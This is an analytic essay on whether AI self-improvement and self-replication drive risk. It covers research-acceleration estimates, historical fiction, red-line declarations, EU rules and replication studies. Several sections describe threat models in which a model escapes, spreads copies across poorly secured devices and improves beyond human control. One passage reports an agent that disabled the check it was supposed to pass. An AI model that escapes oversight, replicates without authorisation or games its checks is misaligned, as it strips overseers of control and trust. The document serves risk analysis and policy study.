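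Greenblatt's formula is a middle position, in which more labour always helps but by less and less. It can't be right for very large changes. Under the formula, a millionfold increase in labour with computing fixed would make progress about 2,000 times as fast, and it is hard to see how anyone could do six years' worth of experiments in a day on the same chips. The formula is more believable for tenfold changes.

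### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI that companies limit how well their models may predict text. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed far more.

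Kaplan's figures also show how much a model can improve after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

This seems to favour those who expect an explosion from software alone. Kaplan even thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a single model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. The two statements are compatible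 because a company can train its final model with relatively little computing power after using a great deal to find out how. So the bottleneck argument still applies to experiments, but the size of the final training run matters less than many people thought.

Growth in computing may also have inflated the record of algorithmic progress in a subtler way. Some algorithms help only a little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. If a company discovers such an algorithm and then buys more chips, the algorithm's benefit grows, and that growth appears in the statistics as research progress. During a software explosion, the number of chips would stay nearly constant, so this extra benefit would not appear.

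Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the better model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. Because r depends on growth rates, which are logarithms of these gains, an estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, below the threshold.

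Davidson doesn't expect the real correction to be that large. He guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, and that their computing power grows much less than threefold in that time. This is plausible, but he has no company data to confirm it. Even a modest correction matters because the middle estimate, 1.2, is so close to 1.

### Has the feedback begun?

The best evidence is still the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's pace of improvement has roughly doubled. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up within a year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks,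 and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

Cotra points out that if the doubling is real and AI caused it, AI must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Capability depends on the computing used in training as well as on algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and the total doubles while the computing part stays the same, the algorithmic part has to triple. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase. Labour is only one of the inputs to better algorithms, and if experiments matter about as much, labour has to rise by the square of that increase, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so she suggests the figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

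Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experimental computing doubles progress, and the computing accounts for nearly half of the effect. When Tadepalli includes the growth in experimental computing, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50 percent. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but training the final model and running experiments are different uses of chips. AI arguably deserves some credit for the extra chips too, if Anthropic bought them because of AI's help. Even so, a software-only explosion would have to happen without extra chips.

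The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more radical doubt in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's models had no such speedup in 2024 but had a very similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same technique a year later. METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, and that AI assistance became the larger factor afterwards. Anthropic redacted the evidence for that later shift.

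Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on which of λ and β is larger, and a single doubling of the pace isn't enough to tell. When a company first puts thousands of capable agents to work on research, N jumps and progress speeds up, even if β is larger and the boost will later fade. The clearest sign of an explosion would be a pace that kept rising while the chips for experiments stayed the same, but nobody has run that test because AI companies keep buying chips. As the nearest substitute, Davidson proposes that companies publish how well each year's algorithms perform with the previous year's computing.

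## How popular accounts joined replication to improvement

Copies of an AI model can speed up improvement if they do AI research. But people predicted that machines would multiply and surpass their makers more than a century before any machine could do research, so they needed another reason why later machines would be better than earlier ones. Several of the best-known authors gave one, but accounts that lack a reason often just use the word "evolution" instead.

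### Butler and human selection

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist, predicted that machines would succeed people as rulers of the earth.

He also named what would drive their progress. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had played the role among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. People develop the machines that serve them and abandon the rest. His example was the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He thought clocks would go extinct if everyone came to use watches.

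Butler thought human selection worked faster than natural selection but made more mistakes. As evidence of its speed, he pointed to the small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. On early pipes the knob was broad and flat so the hot bowl could rest on a table, but it had since shrunk to a useless remnant. He said such remnants were rarer in machines than in animals because people get rid of useless parts more promptly.

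Butler's machines were already improving without copying themselves. People bred them, and Butler wrote that this would remain "always in our hands". Later in the same paragraph he was less sure, and allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs because people would like them to.

The weak point in Butler's argument is his confidence that machines must overtake people, which he called "simply a question of time". He was extrapolating from progress that human engineers had made, and he gave no reason why they should keep finding improvements. His prediction isn't unreasonable, though, since people can often recognise a machine that outdoes them, as Samuel could when his checkers program beat him.

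Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) develops the argument in a chapter called *The Book of the Machines*, most of which is presented as the work of a writer in an imaginary country. This writer fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which [machines] are becoming something very different", not any machine that already exists. He compares the last thousand years of machine progress with the twenty million years he supposes conscious beings have existed, and asks what machines might become in another twenty million, a period twenty thousand times as long as the record he extrapolates from.

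The writer in *Erewhon* considers the objection that if machines can't reproduce, it is hard to see how conscious machines could descend from today's. He replies that machines do reproduce, with help. Red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He also thinks of machines as reproducing collectively, with many different kinds each making parts of the others. Reproduction therefore explains how machines can have descendants, but the descendants are better because of human effort.

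### Machines that design their successors

In early science fiction, machines often took over the work that Butler had left to people. Campbell (1932), in *The Last Evolution*, tells of an alien invasion in the twenty-sixth century that forces intelligent machines to build better ones in a hurry:

1. The machines pool all their scientific knowledge in a new machine, F-1, which takes them a day to build.
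2. A human scientist gives F-1 an idea about hydrogen. F-1 uses it to build F-2, and burns out its own generators in the process. F-2 decides that F-1 isn't worth repairing, because "my type is better".
3. F-2 builds a sphere of pure force, which attacks it. F-2 destroys the sphere and tries again.
4. The second sphere drives off the invaders single-handed.

The progress comes from pooled knowledge, a human idea and deliberate design, with a crude test in step 3. Campbell didn't explain how a machine could design something so far beyond itself, except to say that it combined machine logic with human intuition.

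Copying is a separate ability in the story. One of the last two humans says that F-2 can make a duplicate of itself. The machines also mass-produce nearly ten thousand small warships, but the invasion continues. The enemy still has 9,633 ships, which go on to kill every living thing on Earth outside a single shelter. One better machine then stops the invasion, which thousands of weaker ones had failed to do. The characters call all this "evolution", but it is design search with very few candidates.

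*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes many more stories of this kind. The stories differ in what makes the later machines better.

| Story | What makes later machines better |
|---|---|
| S. Fowler Wright, *Automata* (1929) | Machines design their own offspring |
| Laurence Manning, *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933) | People improve them every year |
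| John W. Campbell, *The Machine* (1935) | People give a thinking machine the task of making better versions of itself |
| Robert Moore Williams, *Robots Return* (1938) | The robots reproduce and evolve over thousands of years |
| Philip K. Dick, *Second Variety* (1953) | Killer robots learn to design new kinds |
| Anatoly Dneprov, *Crabs on the Island* (1958) | Self-copying robots compete with one another |

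*The Machine* presented the central idea of Good's argument thirty years before he did, and neither that idea nor the danger in the story depends on a growing number of machines. The machine looks after its makers so well that they lose their skills and start to worship it, so it leaves.

Dneprov's story describes selection more accurately than much of the non-fiction. An inventor releases one self-copying metal crab on an island with supplies of metal and expects competition to breed better weapons. The crabs evolve, but competition favors those better at getting metal. A large one eventually kills the inventor for the metal in his false teeth.

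### Kemeny, Zuse and Penrose

Non-fiction accounts multiplied in the 1950s, after von Neumann had shown how a machine could copy itself. The mathematician John Kemeny introduced the design to readers of *Scientific American* in *Man Viewed as a Machine* (1955). Its introductory line jumps from self-reproduction to the question of "whether man himself is only a machine". The line suggests a likeness between machines and people, but does not suggest that machines would get better.

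In the article, Kemeny asked whether his machines could evolve, and suggested two additions. An engineer could introduce a few random changes to the description in every cycle, and could limit the supply of raw material so that the machines had to compete for it. These additions are heritable variation and selection, so Kemeny wasn't claiming that copying alone would produce evolution. But competition for raw material favours machines that are good at getting it, whether or not they are good at anything else.

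Two years later the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse made a larger claim. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he gave a lecture in Berlin in May 1957 about a workshop whose machines could together copy every machine in it. He wanted to find the simplest such workshop, which he called a "technical germ-cell", and have it grow into a complete factory. He also imagined each germ-cell making a slightly smaller one, until the smallest was microscopic.

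If every copy were a tenth smaller than its parent, a workshop ten metres across would shrink to a hundredth of a millimetre in about 131 generations. Each copy would differ from its parent in a useful way, but only because someone had instructed the workshop to make smaller copies. Zuse admitted that different physical principles and manufacturing methods apply at different sizes. Somebody would therefore have to redesign the workshop as it shrank.

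At the end of the lecture, Zuse suggested that germ-cells could also manufacture computing devices, and that this might lead to an artificial intelligence better than people at invention and mathematics. He did not explain how the devices would get from calculating to inventing. Making more computers would help someone who already had a method of finding better programs, but would not supply one. Zuse had some excuse, since he was accepting an honorary doctorate and asked the audience to forgive him for speculating more freely than was usual at scientific conferences.

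The simplest replicators of the decade caused more alarm. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden blocks in two shapes, A and B, which could hook together as A-B or B-A. When he shook loose blocks in a narrow channel, they bumped into each other but never linked. If he first added a linked A-B pair, collisions with it tilted the loose blocks so that they formed more A-B pairs. Adding a B-A pair instead produced more B-A pairs.

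In 1958 a genetics congress in Montreal showed a film of Penrose's models. The *Montreal Gazette* reported that such work might lead to an artificial replicator that got "out of control", and called its implications "tremendous" and "a little terrifying". The simplest blocks could not get out of control, because twenty A blocks and twenty B blocks could form at most twenty pairs, and only while somebody shook the channel. There were only two kinds of pair, and each copied only itself, so these blocks faced the same limit that Barricelli had found in his plain numbers.

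However, the *Gazette* was worried about where the work might lead. Penrose later built chains of any length from more elaborate blocks, and argued that such chains could mutate and undergo natural selection. The newspaper's fear didn't depend on mutation or selection, because a replicator can get out of control without improving, as weeds do.

### Grey goo

The grey goo scenario, which Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986), takes this fear about numbers to its extreme. A molecular machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds can double its numbers 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of materials long before.

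None of the 69 billion machines can do anything that the first could not. The scenario does need a first machine that can take living things apart for materials and energy faster than they can recover, but the designers have to supply that ability, and replication only spreads it. Drexler was careful about this point. He compared the goo unfavourably with crabgrass, and wrote that replicators might be "superior in an evolutionary sense" without being valuable. He discussed machines that outthink people in another chapter, where the argument rests on faster hardware and automated design.

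*The Rise and Fall of Humanity*, an earlier popular article published in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in 1970, treats the dangers of self-improvement and self-replication together. It imagines a machine that changes its own structure and behaviour whenever it needs to and is "always winning the chess game", then warns that "the machine and its progeny" might use people as raw material and energy. An unintelligent machine with enough offspring could do the same, and a machine needs no offspring to win at chess. However, the article doesn't attribute the machine's intelligence to replication, because the machine is adaptable from the start.

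### Bill Joy's robot species

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to a much wider audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He observed that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He wanted people to give up research into the most dangerous of these technologies.

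In the essay, the danger from engineered germs and grey goo comes from their numbers alone. A germ that kills half the people it infects can cause a catastrophe by spreading, without becoming deadlier. For robots, Joy added growing intelligence, but he attributed it to engineers making better chips rather than to replication. He expected computers in 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for a robot as intelligent as a person.

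Joy then joined replication to improvement. He wrote that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be only a small step to a robot species, meaning a robot that could make "evolved copies of itself". He didn't specify what he meant by "evolved". If it means redesigned, the step may well be small, because a robot as good at engineering as its designers might be able to improve on their design, which is close to Good's argument. If it means changed by mutation and selection, the step is large, and the later robots might not be more intelligent.

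In his defence, his warning didn't need the word "evolved". Robots that were only as intelligent as people, but could multiply in hours instead of decades, might displace people without ever becoming more intelligent. His essay is strongest where it relies on the number of robots.

### Two explainers of von Neumann

You On AI Field Guide's *Von Neumann Self-Reproducing Automata* derives self-improvement directly from von Neumann's theory. It begins with the sound comparison that a trained AI model is something like von Neumann's description, because a computer can either copy the model's file as data or run it. It then calls self-improvement "the limiting case" of the self-reproduction that von Neumann's design permits.

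If machine M builds another M, which builds another, the series stays at M however long it continues. Self-replication therefore isn't a limiting case of self-improvement in any ordinary sense. A better machine would need a better description, and copying doesn't supply one. The same applies to AI models. Copying a model's file gives a second model of equal ability, and running it gives answers, not a better file. To get a better model, someone or something has to choose new training data or a new method, train the model and test it.

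The guide also likens von Neumann's critical size to the scale past which AI models gain new abilities. But von Neumann's threshold concerned what a machine can build. The other concerns which tasks a model can do when engineers train it at a larger size, and a model that has just become able to do arithmetic still can't build anything.

The guide calls the threshold a "structural precondition" for runaway improvement, which is a weaker claim than predicting that runaway improvement will happen. It also includes the sceptics' reply that human engineers still direct most of the progress.

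Turing Post's explainer separates the two ideas. It notes that people instinctively trace recursive self-improvement to von Neumann, but says he asked "whether a machine could reproduce, not whether it could improve", and credits the question about improvement to Good. This is the better guide to the two theories, but it oversimplifies von Neumann, whose question (E) was about improvement. It is correct to cite him as having asked about improvement, but not as having shown that it follows from reproduction.

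### Four steps from copying to improvement

Von Neumann used the word "explosive" for growing complexity, with the condition "if properly arranged". Some readers leave out the condition and treat the word as a prediction. Good's "intelligence explosion" makes the condition easier to miss, because Good did make a prediction and the two phrases sound alike. Drexler's replicators explode in a third sense, in which only their number grows.

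A second step is to treat exponential growth in number as growth in ability. Twenty doublings multiply anything by about a million. Drexler's replicators would double in number twenty times in less than six hours. Joy expected the power of one computer to double twenty times in thirty years, by 2030. A million personal computers from 2000 would match Joy's future machine in total calculations per second. They might do as well as it on a problem that splits into a million independent parts, but they would be little faster than a single 2000 computer on a problem where each step needs the result of the one before.

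An author who infers greater ability from greater numbers can defend the inference if the work can be divided or if the copies do research. An author who predicts only more output doesn't need that defence. Etzler, whose machines were to multiply tenfold a year, distinguished number from ability. According to Taylor, he expected a person with a talent for sculpture to make one model of each figure, which the machines would then copy. Any improvement in the sculptures would therefore have to come from the sculptor.

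Other writers assume that evolution comes with reproduction, as in Williams's robots and Joy's "evolved copies." The two always occur together in living things, which makes the assumption natural, but engineers can separate them, as Moore and Drexler proposed to do. The Hungarian writer Frigyes Karinthy had imagined something similar in his novel *Voyage to Faremido* (1916). In Taylor's account, Karinthy's machines build their companions in a factory and examine every part, so that each new machine is free of faults. Such inspection would remove harmful changes, and perhaps most of the helpful ones too.

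Even where evolution occurs, it may not lead towards intelligence. The physicist J. D. Bernal saw this in 1929, when he imagined space colonies that build new colonies. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes how he expected the colonies to develop differently and compete for sunlight and asteroid material. He predicted that this variation and competition would lead some colony to leave the solar system.

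Calling deliberate redesign "evolution" causes a related confusion. *The Next Evolution* describes recursive self-improvement as "a kind of supercharged evolutionary process". The description is reasonable for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects among variants, but less so for Good's machine, which needs no offspring or rivals.

The phrase "machines that build machines" covers copying, improvement and much else. Benjamin Disraeli, the novelist and later prime minister, wrote in *Coningsby* (1844) that "the mystery of mysteries is to view machines making machines". He could have seen this in any large engineering works of the time, where lathes cut parts for looms, but a lathe that does this neither copies nor improves itself. Butler wrote more exactly that machinery was becoming "the parent of machines often after its own kind".

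Turing Post uses a modern version of the phrase, "AI that builds AI", but adds that the new model must also improve the system that builds the next one. The company Recursive says its research system, the Eureka Machine, contributed to the design and training of Flint, a model released in October 2026. Flint was therefore built with the help of AI, but it is not a copy of the Eureka Machine. Recursive's next goal is to use Flint to improve the Eureka Machine.

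## Replication and improvement in AI risk arguments and rules

People who write AI principles and laws often put self-replication and self-improvement in the same sentence, as popular writers do. This can be reasonable, since one rule can cover two hazards, but the wording determines what the rule forbids and what anyone checking compliance would have to test.

### From Asilomar to Rome

Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is headed "Recursive Self-Improvement" but also covers self-replication. It requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity".

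The phrase "quality or quantity" distinguishes the two hazards, since self-improvement raises quality and self-replication raises quantity. Only the heading merges them. The drafters gave both hazards the same remedy without specifying what it involves. They also wrote "designed to", which leaves out systems that start copying themselves without anyone intending it. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) repeats the principle unchanged. The Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence*, from 2025, concerns only capability. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence by any method until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

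In March 2024, scientists from China and elsewhere met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of "red lines", things no AI system should be able to do. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is headed "Autonomous Replication or Improvement". Both the heading and the text name replication and improvement separately, but the same red line rules out systems that can do either without explicit human approval and help. It also covers the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

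Later summaries split the line up, listing "replicate" and "improve" as separate items. They include the announcement *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* and the version of the group's Venice statement in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The group's 2026 London declaration is mainly about other dangers, cyberattacks and biological misuse, and treats loss of control over autonomous systems as a future challenge, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

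The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, reverses the Asilomar heading. Its red line called "Autonomous self-replication" would also prohibit systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers present this red line as an example and don't ask signatories to endorse it. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (July 2026) has a clause on improvement alone, under which nobody should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor the systems and, if necessary, halt them.

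### The European Union's wording

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text that helps courts interpret the law, lists risks from models copying themselves or "training other models" (official wording in the European Commission's *Recital 110*). Training another model is not the same as improving. The recital would cover a large model that trains a smaller, weaker one, but not a program that rewrites its own tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. The recital doesn't mention self-improvement, and its wording hasn't changed since the EU adopted the law (*Recital 110*, 2024).

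Improvement does appear in the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists capabilities that could be sources of risk, and a single entry covers the abilities to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". The next entry is the ability to automate AI research. The chapter also defines "loss of control", which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes listed in that definition include self-replication, self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as three separate entries.

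### What a replication test measures

A test of AI self-replication measures whether a model can get a copy of itself running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a success only when the model makes a complete, working replica on another machine without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the code around them and the software they need. A success is like one cycle of von Neumann's machine. The weights do not change, so the copy has the same abilities as the original, though it may run more slowly on a less powerful machine.

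In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models had copied themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), presents copying without human help as an essential step towards AI that outsmarts people. The results don't support that claim. Copying a model that can't outsmart people produces another model that can't, and Good's machine could become cleverer than people without copying itself.

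The follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), goes further by citing the Asilomar principles in its introduction as a warning that replicating and improving would be enough for AI to outsmart humans. Principle 22 contains no such claim. The researchers gave each system ten trials, which can show that a system can copy itself but not how reliably. If a system succeeds in five of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent.

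It is doubtful that the Fudan models crossed the Beijing red line. The researchers told the models to copy themselves, which looks like approval. BGR pointed out that the models also depended on tools the researchers had supplied for operating a computer, which looks like assistance. The objection about tools is somewhat weaker now because people routinely give such tools to AI agents.

Later tests were harder and had more mixed results. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could copy itself and whether the copying would persist and work in different settings. They found significant obstacles, including trouble keeping track of earlier information. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reported 124 runs of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. The model refused the task in 77 runs and produced a working copy in 9 of the other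 47, which is 19 percent of the runs in which it tried and 7 percent of all runs. A smaller model in the same family never completed the task.

Even a high success rate at replication is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports that models with identical success rates can have very different risk profiles. A model that copies itself only on request is less worrying than one that does so unasked, and a test that starts with a request doesn't show which kind a model is.

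### A study and its headlines

The most widely reported replication study, Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, came out on 12 October 2026. It describes experiments at Anthropic with models small enough to run on cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. In simplified tests, the larger model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones could complete the whole process. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and small working replicators "may be possible soon after".

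Most of the coverage was fair, but some of it omitted qualifications. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) included the most important one, that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) omitted this, and reported that small models might replicate by the end of the year without saying that this depended on their rate of improvement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, says such models are perhaps months away from "spreading across gadgets", whereas Zhou and Freeman wrote that they may be months away from being capable of it. A model can have the ability for a long time before anyone releases it with the tools and instructions to spread. The summary of Bonifacic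 (2026), *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, is more sceptical, calling the threat "less novel than it seems".

ABC's report doesn't suggest that the copies would become more capable. In the study, small models are supposed to improve because developers keep training better ones, and replication becomes possible only after that improvement.

Zhou and Freeman use the established term "autonomous replication and adaptation". The adaptation they describe is that a copy could work out how to use an unfamiliar device, but the word may mislead readers by sounding like evolution. A model with fixed weights can solve a new problem without becoming more capable, just as a locksmith may open an unfamiliar lock using only old skills.

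### Harm from many copies of equal ability

The simplest risk argument needs replication but no improvement:

1. A model can start copies of itself on machines that its operators don't control.
2. The copies make new copies faster than people remove the old ones.
3. Each copy can do some harm at its present level of ability, even if only by using up resources.
4. The total harm grows with the number of copies.

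The grey goo scenario and most of Joy's essay rest on an argument like this. Replication tests make the first premise fairly plausible, at least for poorly secured machines.

The second premise has much less support. Zhou and Freeman think the number of copies might take days to double. If it took three days, one copy could become about a million in 60 days if nobody removed any. But if people cleaned devices within about 4.3 days of a copy's arrival on average (the break-even time, which is the doubling time divided by ln 2), copies would on average be removed before replacing themselves, and the population would shrink. Removal could easily be slower than that, since cheap devices often go years without a security update. None of the results above measures removal in the real world, though the obstacles that Raizada and colleagues found suggest that copies may also fail without being removed.

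The first and third premises are also in tension, because the most capable models are the hardest to copy. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says replicating a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos is infeasible at present because of the resources it needs. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would also attract attention. A small model can spread more easily but can do less once it arrives. Having many copies might make up for that in some tasks, such as flooding a website with traffic, which ordinary malicious software already does, but it would help much less with a task that no single copy can do.

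### Harm from one system's growing ability

Another argument needs improvement but no replication:

1. A system can produce a more capable version of itself.
2. The gains continue until people can no longer check or direct what it does.
3. It then acts against people's interests, by its own choice or on someone's instructions.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

Replication tests have almost no bearing on this argument, because a model could fail all of them and still design a better successor on its developer's servers.

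Growing evidence for the first premise comes from AI research itself. For example, Claude's share of new code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent. But people still choose the goals, so this is evidence that AI helps people improve AI, not that a system improves itself alone.

Testing the second premise requires knowing whether the pace of improvement keeps rising, and one doubling at one company isn't enough to tell. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a little evidence for the third premise because one of its agents disabled the check it was supposed to pass, though cheating on a test is very different from harming people.

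The fourth premise could hold even for a single system in a known building with an off switch, because people have to notice the danger while the switch still works and be willing to use it. A company that relied on the system for most of its work, or feared that a competitor would overtake it, might hesitate to turn it off. Governments have heard this concern too. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned in 2025 of losing control through recursive self-improvement.

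### Harm that needs both

Some arguments need copying and improvement together. One takes place inside an AI company:

1. A model can do AI research well enough to replace researchers.
2. The company runs many copies and has enough chips to test their ideas.
3. The extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.
4. People lose control of the much more capable system that results.

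The second and third premises are those of the model that links research speed to the number of copies. Replication tests, which measure whether an AI can copy itself without help, are again irrelevant because here the company makes the copies.

The other argument takes place outside any company. A model escapes, spreads, and then makes itself more capable where nobody can interfere:

1. A model establishes a lasting population of copies outside human control.
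2. Some of the copies find improvements.
3. Those improvements spread through the population faster than people can respond.

The first premise repeats the argument about numbers and has the same uncertainties. The second is harder to satisfy than it may seem. Suppose a million household devices could each do 10¹¹ operations a second. Working together perfectly, they would need about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training computation that the AI Act treats as a sign of an advanced model. Replicators might find improvements that need less computation by editing the code around a fixed model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. They could also replace their weights with those of a better published model. The population would then improve through the work of human developers, as Butler's machines did.

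Natural selection would have little variation to act on, since computers can copy a file billions of digits long without an error. There might be more variation in the case *Personality Self-Replicators* describes, where the small text files that give an agent its instructions and memories spread instead of the model. These files total about 50 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model take up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 360,000 times as much. The files are easy to change, and the changes would pass to the next copy. But selection would favour the files that were copied most, whether or not they made the agent more capable, and the agent's ability would depend mostly on the model that ran it.

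Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organisers of the Global Call, links replication and self-improvement because he thinks they are close in time. In an online discussion of the campaign, he accepted that current systems could not yet replicate at full scale across the internet. But he thought that even if replication didn't kill people directly, self-improvement was "only a few inches away" and was the true catastrophic risk.

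Self-replication and self-improvement overlap, since both require a model to write code, operate computers and recover from mistakes. But the Fudan models copied themselves in 2024, when they were far too weak to do AI research. Almost two years later, much stronger models still could not match a recent human training method in Epoch AI's experiment. Judging by these results, the gap between the two abilities is substantial, although it may now be closing quickly.

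### Should one rule cover both?

The main reason to regulate self-replication and self-improvement together is that either could put AI systems beyond human control. People might be unable to track down every copy of a system that replicates, or to match the abilities of one that improves itself. Copies can also do the work of improving AI systems, so a rule that didn't cover copying would leave open one way for improvement to speed up.

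A joint rule also closes loopholes. A model could get around a ban on only exact copies by changing a few of its weights before copying itself, and a ban on only more capable successors would permit any number of equally capable ones. The Beijing phrase "similar or greater abilities" covers all of these cases, so regulators wouldn't have to decide whether a slightly altered copy was an improvement.

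Copying and improvement have different warning signs. Copying may show up as weights on an unknown machine or as unexplained network traffic, while improvement shows up as rising benchmark scores and faster research. A thousand copies of a model get the same benchmark score as one, and a company's models could become much more capable without any files leaving its computers.

Replication and improvement also need different remedies. Under the EU code, companies keep a register of every place they store an unreleased model's weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. This makes it harder for a model to escape but doesn't slow improvement inside the company. Limits on training aim to slow improvement, but they can't recall a small model that is already spreading. To deal with such models, Anthropic recommends making devices harder to break into and preparing for replicators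 that are "here to stay".

Human permission is also a much better safeguard against copying than against improvement. Companies run many copies of their models every day, and a copy is usually dangerous because nobody approved it. But the companies most likely to start runaway improvement would gladly authorise it, and the wording of the Global Call would then allow it. The Beijing scientists required human assistance as well as approval, which is stricter, but they didn't specify how much. The Rome clause suits improvement better because it requires the means to monitor and halt the process, whoever has approved it.

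A threshold that suits the risk of self-improvement may also miss the risk of self-replication. According to the European Commission, the EU code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 9 billion parameters would therefore need about 185 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than small models usually get. The threshold is a reasonable rough guide to capability, but the models best suited to spreading across household devices would probably fall below it.

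These differences are a good reason to have separate tests and remedies, but not necessarily separate laws. "Loss of control" is a sensible heading for both hazards, and the EU code's definition of it already lists them separately. The code's list of capabilities is less satisfactory because it puts self-replication and self-improvement in one entry, so a company could test only for replication and report that it had checked the entry. The Fudan models would have shown self-replication but not self-improvement, and a single yes or no for the entry would have hidden that difference.
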